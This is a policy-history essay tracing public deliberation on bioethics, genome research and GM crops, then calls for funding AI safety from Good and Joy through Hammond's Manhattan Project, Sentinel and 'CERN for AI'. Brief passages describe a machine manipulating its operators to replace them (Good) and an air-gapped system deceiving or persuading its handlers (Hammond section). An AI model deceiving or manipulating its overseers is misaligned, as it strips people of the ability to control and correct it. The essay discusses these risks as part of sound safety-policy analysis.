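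Evans (2022), in *A Critical History of Bioethics*, gives several reasons why governments like this approach. Unelected officials cannot easily justify a policy by their own moral beliefs, but they can claim to be applying values that all citizens share. A list of four principles makes a decision look like a calculation that outsiders can check. The principles fit the law of a liberal state, which mostly lets people pursue their own good until they harm someone else. Scientists and doctors could accept the principles without changing much of what they already believed. The new profession of bioethics specialised in applying the principles to cases, and this work treated the ends as settled. Theologians had little to contribute to it because they mostly wanted to argue about what the ends should be.

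By this account, commissions did not simply discriminate against religion. In an early summary of his findings, Evans noted that some styles of secular argument, including arguments from absolute duty, had also lost influence.

### Rival explanations and objections

Evans considers two other explanations, which Ritola, in a review also titled *Playing God?*, calls "expanding democracy" and "macro-historical". The expanding democracy explanation is that religious arguments gave way as more people joined the discussion, because a country of many faiths needed a neutral language. The macro-historical explanation is that modern societies inevitably replace argument about ultimate values with calculation about means, a process sociologists have described since Max Weber in the early twentieth century.

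Evans answers the democratic explanation by arguing that scientists wanted commissions in order to have less democracy. Lysaught (2006), in *And Power Corrupts…*, quotes his finding that they feared an "excitable" public would shut down their research. Evans also argues that particular people with particular interests brought the change about, rather than an inevitable process. His argument about democracy is only partly convincing. Scientists may well have wanted to avoid the voters, but any public body in a country of many religions would still have had trouble writing rules in theological terms.

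Paul Root Wolpe, a bioethicist who admired the book, raises a more damaging objection to its method. Evans classified writers by how they argued and did not count anyone who argued about ultimate ends as a bioethicist. His finding that bioethicists make thin arguments therefore follows from his definition. The definition also excludes the theologian Paul Ramsey, whom most bioethicists regard as a founder of their field, and Leon Kass, whom President George W. Bush chose to chair a national bioethics council. Wolpe adds that the commissions' language differed little from that of earlier codes of research ethics, such as the Nuremberg Code of 1947.

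Ritola thinks that Evans pays too little attention to whether the arguments were good. Scientists may have answered the charge of "playing God" with a convenient comparison to ordinary medicine, but the people making the charge still needed to say what it meant. He also objects that Evans sometimes treats thick debate, which is about ends, as if it belonged to people who judge acts by their intrinsic rightness, when people who judge acts by their results can argue about ends just as well.

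*Splicing Life* is mixed evidence for Evans's thesis. The commission asked theologians for their views, which gave it little ground for a prohibition. One of the scholars who commented, James Childress, was a professor of religious studies who had also co-written the standard textbook on the four principles, so the two professions overlapped more than Evans's story suggests. But the commission then decided that secular observers had essentially the same concerns and that it need not keep the argument in religious form. This is the kind of translation Evans describes, and the belief that a child is a gift is hard to preserve in secular terms.

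Wolpe also asks whether government commissions should discuss ultimate ends at all. He thinks a liberal society does that in newspapers, places of worship and conversation at work. Congress's next attempt gives his view some support. It created a biomedical ethics committee in 1985, but members of Congress fought over abortion and the committee had collapsed by 1990. But Lammers (2002) points out in *Squelching moral debate* that taxpayers fund much of the research. If people discuss its purpose only outside government, officials will keep spending money on purposes that nobody has publicly defended.

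According to a review in Commonweal, Evans's 2012 book on the future of bioethics advised bioethicists to work with social scientists to find out which values citizens hold, and then to assess proposals against those values. Bioethicists would then rely less on the four principles. But a survey can replace deliberation only if people would not change their minds after hearing the arguments.

### A share of the budget for ethics

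The Human Genome Project, which ran from 1990 to 2003, funded research on its ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI). James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, initially led the NIH's part of the project. In 1988 he announced that some of its funds would go to ELSI research.

Sources give the share of the American Human Genome Project's budget spent on ethics as 3 to 5 per cent, partly because two agencies funded the project. The NIH started at about 3 per cent and rose to 5, which Congress made a legal minimum in 1993, while the Department of Energy stayed at about 3. On a project of roughly $3 billion, 3 to 5 per cent is $90 million to $150 million. No government had spent nearly as much on the ethics of a single technology, and people proposing research programmes on AI have since cited this funding as a model.

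Most of the money went on grants to lawyers, philosophers, social scientists and doctors. They studied who should see a person's genetic test results, whether insurers and employers might misuse them, how doctors should introduce new tests, and what patients needed to know before agreeing to one. One group of projects tried out ways of offering people a test for the cystic fibrosis gene before it became routine. Other grants paid for teaching materials and public education.

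ELSI had its clearest influence on laws against genetic discrimination. Its advisers recommended in the 1990s that health insurers should not use genetic information to refuse people cover or charge them more. A 1996 federal law restricted the practice in group health plans, and the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 extended protection to individual health insurance and employment. Patients' groups and members of Congress had also pressed for these laws, so ELSI deserves only part of the credit. But its researchers had identified the problem and proposed rules before many people had taken a genetic test.

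The main criticism of ELSI is that it had no power over the project whose consequences it studied. Its researchers could publish a paper about a danger, but they could not delay or redirect the sequencing, and no agency had to answer them. In 1992 a House of Representatives committee complained that the programme had no proper route from research to policy, and called for an independent body to provide one. Lori Andrews, a lawyer who chaired ELSI's advisory group, resigned in 1996 after disputes over its funding and independence. Sceptics also wondered how strongly scholars would criticise a programme that paid their salaries.

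This last worry is easy to overstate, since ELSI's share of the budget was fairly secure and some grant holders were severe critics of genetics. Its lack of authority mattered more. ELSI produced research on how genetic testing affects people, but it did not organise public deliberation on whether the country should map the genome or what the map was for. Congress had already decided to pay for the mapping.

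### Technology assessment in Washington and Copenhagen

In 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which was independent of the agencies that funded the science, to explain new technologies to its members. Six senators and six representatives, half from each party, oversaw the office. The President's Commission listed three OTA studies of genetics under way or complete by 1982. The first covered engineered microbes, plants and animals, the second genetic screening of workers, and the third America's competitive position in biotechnology. The first, published in 1981, set out policy options for Congress and the arguments for and against each.

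OTA's staff worked with panels of experts and representatives of interested organisations, in which ordinary citizens had little part. The staff generally listed options without recommending one, which helped them keep the trust of both parties. In 1995 a new Republican majority that had promised to shrink government stopped the office's funding, then about $22 million a year, though Congress never repealed the law that created it. Critics said that OTA's reports took too long and that Congress could get the same advice elsewhere. The funding was easy to cut because the office had few supporters outside Washington.

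Denmark gave ordinary citizens a much larger role. In the mid-1980s its parliament set up the Danish Board of Technology, which held its first consensus conference in 1987, on gene technology in industry and farming. The board borrowed the name and format from the US National Institutes of Health, where panels of medical experts met to agree on the value of a treatment. The Danes put lay people on the panel instead and had them question experts.

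For a typical conference, the board advertised for volunteers, or in later years wrote to a random sample of citizens, and chose a panel of about 14 people of different ages, jobs and backgrounds. The panel spent two weekends learning about the subject and deciding which questions to ask, and helped choose the experts. At a public conference of three or four days, the experts answered the questions and the panel cross-examined them. The panel then wrote its report, often working late into the night. Experts could correct factual mistakes but could not change the conclusions. The board sent the report to members of parliament, who had no obligation to act on it.

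After Denmark's 1987 conference, parliament excluded genetic engineering of animals from a national biotechnology research programme, as the panel had wanted. A later panel opposed genetic testing by employers and insurers, and legal limits on it followed. It is hard to say how much the panels caused these decisions. Many politicians already agreed with the panel, since Denmark had passed a strict law on gene technology in 1986, before the first conference.

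The Danish design let the lay panel choose its own questions, which few other schemes have done. This made it harder for officials to leave out the issues people cared about, although fourteen volunteers cannot statistically represent a country. In 2011 the board, like OTA before it, lost its basic government funding, but it continued as an independent foundation.

### GM Nation?

Britain tried to involve far more people. By the late 1990s many British shoppers were refusing genetically modified (GM) food, and campaigners were pulling up trial crops. In 2001 a government advisory commission on agricultural biotechnology recommended a national debate before ministers decided whether farmers could grow GM crops commercially. The government agreed, and ordered separate reviews of the science and the economics to run alongside the debate. It paid about £500,000 plus some extra expenses for the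 debate, but gave control of it to an independent steering board under Malcolm Grant, a law professor.

The organisers began in November 2002 with nine workshops, most of them for members of the public with no special interest in GM crops. They used these to find out how people saw the issue, so that officials and scientists would not set all the questions. Participants wanted to discuss who would profit from GM crops and whether they could trust the government, as well as whether the food was safe.

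The main debate lasted about six weeks in June and July 2003. The board held six large regional meetings, local councils and other organisations held around 40 more, and groups across the country arranged hundreds more. The board estimated that there were 675 meetings. Attendance is also uncertain, but the usual estimate is about 20,000 people. The board received about 37,000 completed questionnaires, many of them through its website.

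More than half of the respondents never wanted to see GM crops grown in Britain, and about nine in ten thought that profit drove the technology more than the public interest did. The board's report of September 2003 described general unease, little support for early commercial growing, and widespread distrust of government and large companies. Participants also wanted more research and more information from sources they could trust.

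Anyone could attend a meeting or fill in a questionnaire, so the participants had selected themselves. Supporters of GM crops said that campaigners had packed the debate. The organisers had foreseen this and recruited a separate group of 77 people, chosen to reflect the population and to exclude those already active on the issue. They met in small groups, spent two weeks researching the subject themselves, and met again. At first their views were milder than those of people at the open meetings. As they learned more, they became more willing to accept that GM crops might have some benefits, for example in medicine or for poor countries, but also more worried about the risks. The board concluded that the general public was less hostile than the self-selected participants but shared their unease.

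Tom Horlick-Jones and colleagues, who evaluated the debate, thought this went too far. In a national survey they commissioned shortly afterwards, about 36 per cent of respondents opposed GM food, 13 per cent supported it and 39 per cent did neither. The open meetings had given a poor picture of this last and largest group. The evaluators also found that the organisers had too little time and money, and that most people without a prior interest never took part.

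The 77 recruits provide the best evidence of what deliberation adds, but they were few, and the process relied mainly on open meetings and questionnaires. A survey could have measured opinion more accurately for less money, and a Danish-style panel could have examined the evidence in more depth. The one advantage of the open meetings over both was that anyone who cared about the decision could speak.

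The debate's effect on policy is hard to separate from that of the farm trials, whose results researchers published in October 2003. Growing GM beet and oilseed rape with the weedkillers they were designed to withstand had harmed wildlife more than growing conventional varieties, while growing GM maize had harmed it less. In March 2004 the government said it saw no scientific case for a general ban and would judge each crop separately. It opposed growing the beet and oilseed rape and approved the maize in principle, with conditions. Ministers acknowledged the public's unease and promised to protect consumers' choice, but their decisions on the three crops followed the trial results. Weeks later Bayer, which owned the maize, abandoned it because the conditions would make it unprofitable. Britain therefore grew no commercial GM crops, as most of the debate's participants had wanted, although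 the government had not agreed with them.

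## First calls and first trials on AI, 1965 to 2022

Proposals to study the dangers of AI are older than the dispute over recombinant DNA. They led to very little for almost fifty years, and the first substantial funding, in 2015, came from private donors.

### Good's association and Joy's relinquishment

Irving John Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes, published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far outdo the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He believed that human survival depended on building the first such machine early, but also that building it could lead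 to the extermination of the human race.

In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), Good suggested starting an association to deal with the dangers. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline that the AI safety researcher Luke Muehlhauser posted under his pen name, quotes his reasoning. Good argued that the consequences of the machine would be so large that people should start thinking about them even if it was unlikely to arrive soon, and he hoped people would discuss the safeguards thoroughly by 1980. He did not think keeping a hand on the power switch would be enough. A clever machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and later replace them with robots, so he thought people had to pay attention to what the machine was trying to do.

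Good had suggested in 1962 that there should eventually be only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations. But he did not mention government money in his summary of the 1970 paper, and an association could have been just a club of interested scientists. Nobody seems to have started one. The nearest equivalent, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, was founded in 2000 as a small American charity.

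In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, reached a far larger audience with an essay in *Wired* magazine, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". Joy worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building things atom by atom) and robotics. Their products might copy themselves, so one accident or attack could spread without limit. Building an atomic bomb takes rare materials and large factories, but he feared knowledge alone might be enough to misuse these technologies. Companies were developing them for profit, and there was no money in publicising the dangers.

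Joy proposed "relinquishment", which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies and the research that leads to them. His main precedent was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, which an international treaty extended to other countries in 1972. He accepted that inspectors would need access to company laboratories and computer networks on an unprecedented scale. He also wanted scientists to take something like a doctor's oath. He asked for a much larger discussion among people from many backgrounds, and suggested that the American Academy of Arts and Sciences organise it. He did not ask the government to pay for research on making AI safe.

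The essay was popular even with people who thought it was wrong. Karin (2000), the director of an American supercomputing partnership, disagreed with most of Joy's analysis but called the discussion invaluable and said scientists and engineers had a duty to join it. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose optimistic forecasts had first alarmed Joy, replied in *Promise and Peril* (2000) that the technologies were inevitable and better handled through ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. Joy's precedent was weaker than he suggested, because the Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty and then secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for most of the next twenty years.

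### The AAAI panel

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel of leading AI researchers to consider the long-term future of their field. They worked by email and telephone for several months and met in February 2009 at Asilomar, where biologists had discussed recombinant DNA in 1975. Horvitz and Selman, who chaired the panel, wrote in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009) that they had chosen the site mainly because it was a fabulous place to meet, and partly for its association with the 1975 meeting.

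They thought the two situations were otherwise very different. The biologists had met during a pause in fast-moving research, whereas AI researchers openly called their progress somewhat disappointing. The panel was sceptical of an intelligence explosion and of any large-scale loss of control, but it wanted more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems. Some members also wanted technical work to define an intelligence explosion more precisely, so that people could estimate how likely one was.

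Other recommendations concerned nearer-term problems, such as protecting privacy, making systems explain their reasoning, and preparing for malicious software that could learn about its victims. The panel saw value in involving ethicists, psychologists and lawyers, but gave the public a smaller role. One subgroup wanted to tell people that the radical outcomes were unlikely and educate them about AI's promise, which is one-way communication rather than deliberation.

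The panel's scepticism soon faded among AI researchers. In a later talk, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman, the other chair, recalled that most warnings in 2009 had come from outside AI and had seemed alarmist. Five years later, many researchers had changed their minds because progress seemed to be accelerating, especially in machine perception. By then Horvitz was funding a long-running study of AI at Stanford University, modelled on the panel. Its first report, in 2016, called for more public and private money for research on AI's effects on society.

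### McGinnis's case for grants

John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, made the first detailed argument for government funding. In *Accelerating AI* (2010) he proposed that the United States support "friendly AI" instead of banning or heavily regulating AI research. He borrowed the term from the Singularity Institute and used it for a machine with human-like mental abilities that will not decide on its own to harm people.

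He first argues that bans fail. Countries gain a military advantage from AI, so if the United States gave it up, hostile governments would have even more reason to develop it. A treaty would have to cover everyone, and inspectors could not enforce it. They already struggled to detect nuclear weapons programmes, which need large facilities and can follow only a few technical routes. AI had many possible routes, and a researcher could work on it in a garage. Even at home, a government would have to stop people from doing something cheap and potentially very profitable.

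McGinnis thought Joy's oath would fail too. Many scientists would refuse it because they did not share Joy's fears, and others would break it for money. Governments would not let military researchers keep the oath. Even scientists who wanted to comply could not tell which discoveries would eventually lead to dangerous machines.

McGinnis then argued that the danger was manageable. Humans seek power because evolution rewarded ancestors who put themselves and their relatives first, but engineers need not build machines that way. The more likely problem was a machine that was indifferent to people and harmed them while solving some other problem. He considered indifference much easier to fix than malice because programmers could make a machine take human values into account, although somebody had to make sure that they did.

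McGinnis proposed grants to give researchers a reason to take safety seriously. He thought that if friendly systems kept a lead in computing power, they could help defend against less friendly ones. He also wanted public support for AI because it could analyse the risks and benefits of other new technologies faster than people could. He thought governments would need such help with nanotechnology and biotechnology, so he wanted AI to advance quickly as well as safely.

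McGinnis chose grants over rules because officials did not know enough to write a list of requirements for friendly AI. He doubted that a prize would work for the same reason, since a prize needs a goal that judges can measure. The NIH avoids this problem in medicine by letting researchers propose projects and asking other experts to rank them. Under his plan, panels of computer scientists and cognitive scientists would choose projects that both advanced AI and included suitable safeguards. For example, given two equally clever new learning methods, a panel might prefer the one that came with a way to limit what the system could do. The programme would start small and grow only if it worked.

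The Singularity Institute also thought relinquishment was infeasible, but it seemed to want the government to stay out altogether. McGinnis disagreed because he could not rule out unfriendly AI. He thought dangerous motives might emerge unexpectedly, especially if developers made AI systems compete in something like evolution. He admitted that grants might not succeed.

### Objections to the grants plan

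McGinnis's claims about bans and grants both depend on AI research being cheap. In 2010 he wrote that institutions no richer than colleges were doing it, but today most leading models come from companies with very large budgets. A ban on the most advanced systems is therefore less hopeless than he thought, because inspectors could find a large data centre more easily than a garage. Grants are also less powerful, because a company that can pay for its own research does not need to please a review panel. His argument against bans still holds for smaller models that people can download and modify.

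Indifference may also be harder to fix than McGinnis assumed. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, argued in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015) that people cannot adequately describe their values in any set of rules, so a machine would have to learn them statistically from human behaviour and judgements. His own design for this had eight parts, and he warned that anything so complex probably contained errors. This strengthens the case for research but makes McGinnis's confidence in the result look premature.

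The plan could also increase the danger it was meant to reduce. Reviewers would favour projects that made AI more capable, and others could copy the advances without the safeguards. McGinnis would probably have accepted this risk, given how much he expected from faster progress. Someone who thinks safety research is already behind would want the panels to fund only safeguards.

A government can also combine grants with rules. The NIH, which McGinnis took as his model, enforced its recombinant DNA guidelines through its grants. His objection to vague or premature rules is reasonable, but it does not apply to rules about matters officials already understand.

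His panels would have consisted entirely of scientists, with no role for the public. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, complained more generally that people had treated the danger as a technical problem and not a political one. Pueyo, an ecologist, imagined a world in which engineers had solved the problem of giving machines the right goals, but firms competed with hardly any political limits. The firms that kept wages, taxes and payments to owners as low as possible would grow fastest, and so survive. Most people, including the rich, might end up worse off. This thought experiment shows that a review panel could approve the right technical projects and still leave open who would benefit from them. Its assumptions are extreme, so it does not show that most people are likely to end up worse off.

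### Private money comes first

Hibbard was more interested than McGinnis in the public's role. He expected the greatest risks to be political, because AI could let a small group of people gain power over everyone else. He argued that developers were in effect making decisions for everyone, and that the law should treat them as humanity's representatives. He therefore wanted them to publish their designs and test results so that people could make informed decisions about policy.

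In his book, first put online in 2014, Hibbard wrote that the "obvious next step" was for public awareness of the dangers to lead to public funding for research. The American military already funded some work on the ethics of armed robots, but the main centre for research on the general problem, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), relied mostly on donations. Hibbard paid for his own research out of his pension. He did not explain how awareness would lead to government funding, and at first it led to more donations.

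In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a charity founded the year before, published an open letter calling for research on making AI "robust and beneficial". A robust system keeps working as intended when conditions change. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge University counted more than 70 signatories on 11 January, in its *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). They included Horvitz, the AAAI's new president Tom Dietterich, and all three founders of DeepMind, the AI company that Google had bought in 2014. More than 8,000 people eventually signed. The letter called for research, not restrictions, which probably made it easier for people who disagreed about the danger to sign.

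Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, gave $10 million within days and said that the agreement among leading researchers had persuaded him. CSER (2015) reported that most of it would go to technical research and the rest to fields such as law, economics and ethics. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, added $1,186,000. Kumar (2015) reported in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* that nearly 300 teams applied and the institute chose 37 to share about $7 million over up to three years, or roughly $190,000 each. Three teams worked on getting AI systems to learn what people want by watching what they do. Others studied systems that explain their decisions, the economic effects of AI, and human control of weapons.

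This was much like McGinnis's programme, with competing proposals and a modest start, except that a billionaire, Elon Musk, funded it instead of the government. Francesca Rossi, who led the main international AI conference and received one of the grants, said that it filled a gap in international funding. The gap existed even though the American government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015, over a hundred times Musk's gift.

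### The White House workshops and the second Asilomar

Between May and July 2016, the White House science office held four public workshops with universities and other partners, in Seattle, Pittsburgh, New York and Washington, D.C. They covered law and governance, uses of AI for the public good, safety and control, and social and economic effects. The office also invited written comments and received 161. In the terms used for other technologies, this combined stakeholder meetings with public consultation. Specialists did most of the talking, and nobody chose participants to represent the population.

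Two documents followed in October. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* concluded that long-term worries about superintelligent AI should have little effect on current policy, and that the best preparation was to work on existing problems of safety, security and privacy while investing in some research on longer-term risks. *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* set out seven strategies, including one on safety and security and another on ethical, legal and social implications. Unlike the Human Genome Project, the plan set no money aside for studying these implications. The Trump administration kept all seven strategies when it updated the plan in 2019.

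Some public money followed. In 2017 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began a programme on AI systems that can explain their decisions, and in 2019 the National Science Foundation and Amazon each promised $10 million for research on fairness in AI. Britain announced a £33 million programme on trustworthy autonomous systems in 2020. These programmes addressed problems that the AAAI panel would have recognised, but research on controlling systems more capable than people still depended mainly on donors and AI companies.

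In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute brought more than 100 AI researchers, company leaders and scholars from other fields to Asilomar. Participants worked in small groups to revise principles that the organisers had collected from earlier reports, then voted on them. The institute kept the 23 that at least 90 per cent supported. One was that investment in AI should come with funding for research on making it beneficial, including hard questions in law, ethics and economics. This principle did not specify who should pay. The high threshold favoured statements general enough for almost everyone to accept.

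Several thousand people signed the principles, and California's legislature endorsed them in a 2018 resolution. They had less practical effect than the biologists' 1975 recommendations because no agency made the AI principles a condition of its grants, and the companies at the meeting did not depend on grants.

### The first public deliberations

Members of the public began to deliberate on AI around this time, but mostly on systems that hospitals, employers or the police might soon use. Hardly anyone asked them about the very capable machines that had worried Good and Joy.

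The largest early exercise took place in Quebec. In November 2017 the University of Montreal published a draft declaration on responsible AI with seven principles, and over the following year invited people to discuss it. More than 500 citizens, experts and representatives of organisations took part, many of them in workshops at public libraries. Small groups read stories set in 2025 about AI in places such as schools and courts, then identified the ethical problems and suggested what to do about them. The invitation was open, so participants were self-selected, and the university's team wrote the final text.

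The discussions seem to have changed the draft of the Montreal Declaration. The final version, published in December 2018, has ten principles, and those on solidarity, diversity, prudence and sustainable development were not separate principles in the draft. Many people and organisations signed it, but signing was voluntary, as it was for the Rome Call that the Vatican launched in 2020. No authority had agreed in advance to answer the Montreal participants or carry out their recommendations.

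Britain used smaller groups. The Royal Society of Arts, a charity, worked with DeepMind on a citizens' jury about automated decisions and published the results in 2019. A few dozen people heard from experts and considered uses such as recruitment, health care and criminal justice. They were willing to accept some of these uses on conditions including human oversight and a way to challenge a decision, but nobody was obliged to meet those conditions. The charity used the experience to write a guide for other organisations that wanted to consult the public.

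Two other juries had a clearer route to policy. In early 2019 a health research centre in Manchester and the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, held one in Coventry and one in Manchester. Each lasted five days and had 18 members, selected from volunteers to resemble the wider population. The jurors had to choose among three imaginary AI systems. The most accurate could not explain its decisions, the least accurate could explain them fully, and the third was in between.

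The jurors made this choice for four situations. When the system was diagnosing strokes or matching kidneys to patients, most jurors preferred accuracy. When it was screening job applicants or deciding which offenders to send on a rehabilitation programme, they valued explanations at least as much. A patient having a stroke mainly needed the right diagnosis, but a rejected applicant could use an explanation to do better next time, and it could also help people notice bias.

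The regulator and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, were already preparing guidance on explaining AI decisions. The regulator used the juries' findings, and the 2020 guidance advises organisations to fit the explanation to the situation. Of the early deliberations on AI, this one has the best evidence of influence, probably because a public body had a specific document to write and asked a question that would help it do so. But this also made the question narrow, since the jurors compared ways of automating a decision and could not vote to leave it to a person.

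In 2020 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, asked the 50 members of the public on its Citizens' Biometrics Council what would make it acceptable to identify people by their faces, voices or other bodily features. In their 2021 report, the members called for stronger laws, an independent oversight body and minimum standards for the technology. A legal review commissioned by the institute also recommended new legislation in June 2022. The government had commissioned neither the council nor the review, and by the end of 2022 it had not introduced such a law.

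## Proposals for a crash programme on AI safety, from 2023

In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, and very capable AI no longer seemed a distant worry. The following March, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking developers for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Several writers thought the companies would never agree to stop. They wanted governments to pay for enough safety research to catch up, on a much larger scale than the grants McGinnis had suggested in 2010.

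### Hammond's Manhattan Project

Samuel Hammond, an American economist, made the best-known proposal in Politico in May 2023. He gave the details a week later in *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety*, published by the Foundation for American Innovation. He wanted the American government to compel the leading AI companies to join a project under civilian officials, probably in the Department of Energy. The companies would disclose their plans in confidence, agree on safety rules and do alignment research together. The government would build data centres with no connection to outside networks. It would also provide other computers for university researchers to examine large models, and would use these computers to train models for its own use.

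Hammond sorted AI work into tiers, much as biologists sort laboratories by danger. Companies could freely do "green" work, such as building products on existing models. "Orange" work included training a model somewhat more powerful than GPT-4, and would require confidential disclosure, outside audits and secrecy about the model's weights, which are the numbers it learns in training and needs to run. "Red" work could take place only in the government's secure data centres. Officials might use the amount of computing as a rough guide to the tier, but they would have to lower the threshold as training became more efficient.

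Hammond also wanted the government to build models far more powerful than companies could yet afford, including some that might be dangerous. This would show officials what future systems could do, years before companies sold them. Researchers could deliberately train models to misbehave and study how they fail, work he considered too risky for a private company. He accepted that the project might accidentally create a superintelligent system, but preferred to find that out under controlled conditions. If alignment turned out to be extremely hard, the project might at least produce solid evidence for shutting the work down.

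This last argument depends heavily on the containment working. A system kept off the internet by an air gap could still deceive or persuade the people who work with it. Hammond expected his researchers to look for deception, so he can hardly assume they would always recognise it in time.

### The San Francisco Project and Sentinel

The sociologist who proposed the San Francisco Project in Salon that same month agreed that a pause was politically infeasible, because AI promised enormous profits and software is hard to regulate. But the project would not build more powerful models to study. Its researchers would still need leading models to experiment on, and the sociologist did not explain how they would get them from the companies.

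In June 2023 the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former British prime minister, proposed a national laboratory, provisionally named Sentinel, to test advanced AI and act as the "brain" of a British and later an international regulator. Companies might give Sentinel access to their models voluntarily at first. Later, member governments could refuse to buy any highly capable model that Sentinel had not evaluated. The institute thought AI was changing too fast for regulators to write rules and leave the science to others, so it wanted one organisation to do both.

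Sentinel's scientists would stay close to the most advanced systems but would not push capabilities further unless safety improved too. They would forecast whether superintelligent systems were likely within two years and, if so, help coordinate a slowdown. They would also look for alternatives to large language models, because companies were concentrating on whatever they could sell most easily. The institute named no budget but pointed out that DeepMind had been spending about £1 billion a year. It thought funding nothing would be better than funding a laboratory too small to matter. The AI Safety Institute that Britain created in November 2023 took on the testing but did not become a regulator.

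### A CERN for AI

CERN is a particle physics laboratory near Geneva that 12 European states founded in 1954. Seifert's *all sounds good except when you look* credits most of the organising to one Italian physicist, Edoardo Amaldi. Each of CERN's 25 member states has one vote on its council and sends two delegates, usually an official and a scientist. Members pay roughly in proportion to their national income. CERN builds and runs the accelerators, while most of the physicists who use them work for universities elsewhere. Its founding treaty rules out military work and requires it to make its results public. According to *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020), CERN's largest machine, the Large Hadron Collider, took about ten years to build and cost an average of $475 million a year.

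People use the phrase "CERN for AI" to mean several things. Some mean an international institute that tests companies' models, and others mean shared computers for European researchers or a public rival to the American companies. A few mean a single international project that would replace the competing efforts to build the most powerful systems. This last version would do the most to end the race between developers, but it is the hardest to achieve because companies and governments would have to give up their own projects.

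The European version has the most political support. In 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, promised to propose a European AI Research Council that would pool resources as CERN does. Her stated aim was to make Europe a leader in AI innovation. *CERN for AI*, a report from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, supports the idea, arguing that large general-purpose models cost too much for any single European organisation.

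The think tank's researchers then drew up a blueprint, *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), which put the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years, more than 20 times what the collider cost per year. The centre would study how models work, scale up promising approaches into cutting-edge systems, develop uses for them and improve the hardware. *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, also from the think tank (Centre for Future Generations), estimates that the AI centre would need about 200,000 advanced Nvidia chips, at no more than five sites.

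Petropoulos and colleagues prefer the model of the Pentagon's DARPA, which gives individual programme directors wide freedom to choose and fund projects. Despite its name, the blueprint borrows little from how CERN works. Outside teams would do the open research and in-house teams the sensitive work. Member countries would keep ultimate control through a board of their representatives, advised by two expert boards. The first members would be European countries and close partners such as Canada, and countries that joined later might get less access to sensitive technology.

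Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens, two AI professors, want something closer to CERN itself. In CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026), they call for one permanent research centre with the same independence and stability, and warn against diluting the idea. Their main purpose is also to restore Europe's technological sovereignty.

CERN is an awkward model for either plan. No company was racing to build a particle collider, and nobody could sell its findings. An AI centre would compete with some of the world's richest companies, and it could not safely publish everything. If it started several years behind them, it might add another competitor without making the leading systems safer. Petropoulos and colleagues reply that DeepSeek, a Chinese company with relatively modest resources, had shown that newcomers could still catch up. They also doubt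 that Europe can shape a technology it does not build. These are reasonable arguments for a European AI industry, but they do not show that other developers would adopt the centre's safer methods.

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, supports a CERN for AI with more emphasis on international safety. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, he attributes the inaction mainly to the lack of a detailed plan, especially one that fits the interests of companies and countries. The European blueprint partly fills this gap, but it appeals to Europe's interests rather than everyone's.

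### The Human Genome Project as a model

Other writers wanted publicly funded AI that everyone could use. Martin Goodson, who runs an AI company, argued for this in a talk to the European Commission in October 2023. *An AI for humanity* (Goodson, 2023) compares OpenAI to Celera, the company that tried to gain commercial control of the human genome in the 1990s. Publicly funded scientists released their own genome data every day so that Celera could not patent it first. Goodson wanted an international project to do the same with AI by building an open model better than the commercial ones. He thought governments could then share out the wealth from AI instead of leaving it to one or two companies.

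Goodson dismissed the risk of human extinction as a distraction created by technology companies. He also dismissed Britain's planned safety institute, comparing it to a genome project that only checked Celera's data for errors. His project is therefore a crash programme for public access to AI. Safety research would be a side activity, like the Human Genome Project's grants for research on ethical, legal and social implications.

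Lilian Coral, writing in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, makes a similar proposal but takes the risks more seriously. She wants governments and companies to agree on rules for releasing models, much as genome researchers agreed in Bermuda to publish their data within 24 hours. She also wants a public language model for civic institutions. To show that such projects pay, she cites an estimate that the genome project cost Congress $3.8 billion and produced $796 billion in economic impact. That figure is a poor guide to what public money achieved, because it includes activity across a whole industry, some of which would presumably have been possible anyway with Celera's sequencing.

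Coral admits that AI has no natural finishing point, whereas the genome project could end with a completed genome. A more serious difference for safety is that a DNA sequence is only information about the body, while a downloaded model can carry out tasks for whoever has it. If researchers later found that the model helped people make weapons, they could not recall the copies. The genome project's openness therefore suits publishing safety methods better than releasing very capable models.

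### Byrd's estimate of the staff needed

Donald Byrd, a computer scientist at Indiana University, tried to estimate how many people a crash programme would need. In *A+AI*, Byrd (2024) starts from a recommendation by Yoshua Bengio and other prominent researchers that companies and governments spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethics. If staff numbers follow budgets, this means one safety researcher for every two people doing other AI research. Byrd cites an estimate that the actual ratio was one to 30, and concludes that the world needs at least 15 times as many safety researchers as it has.

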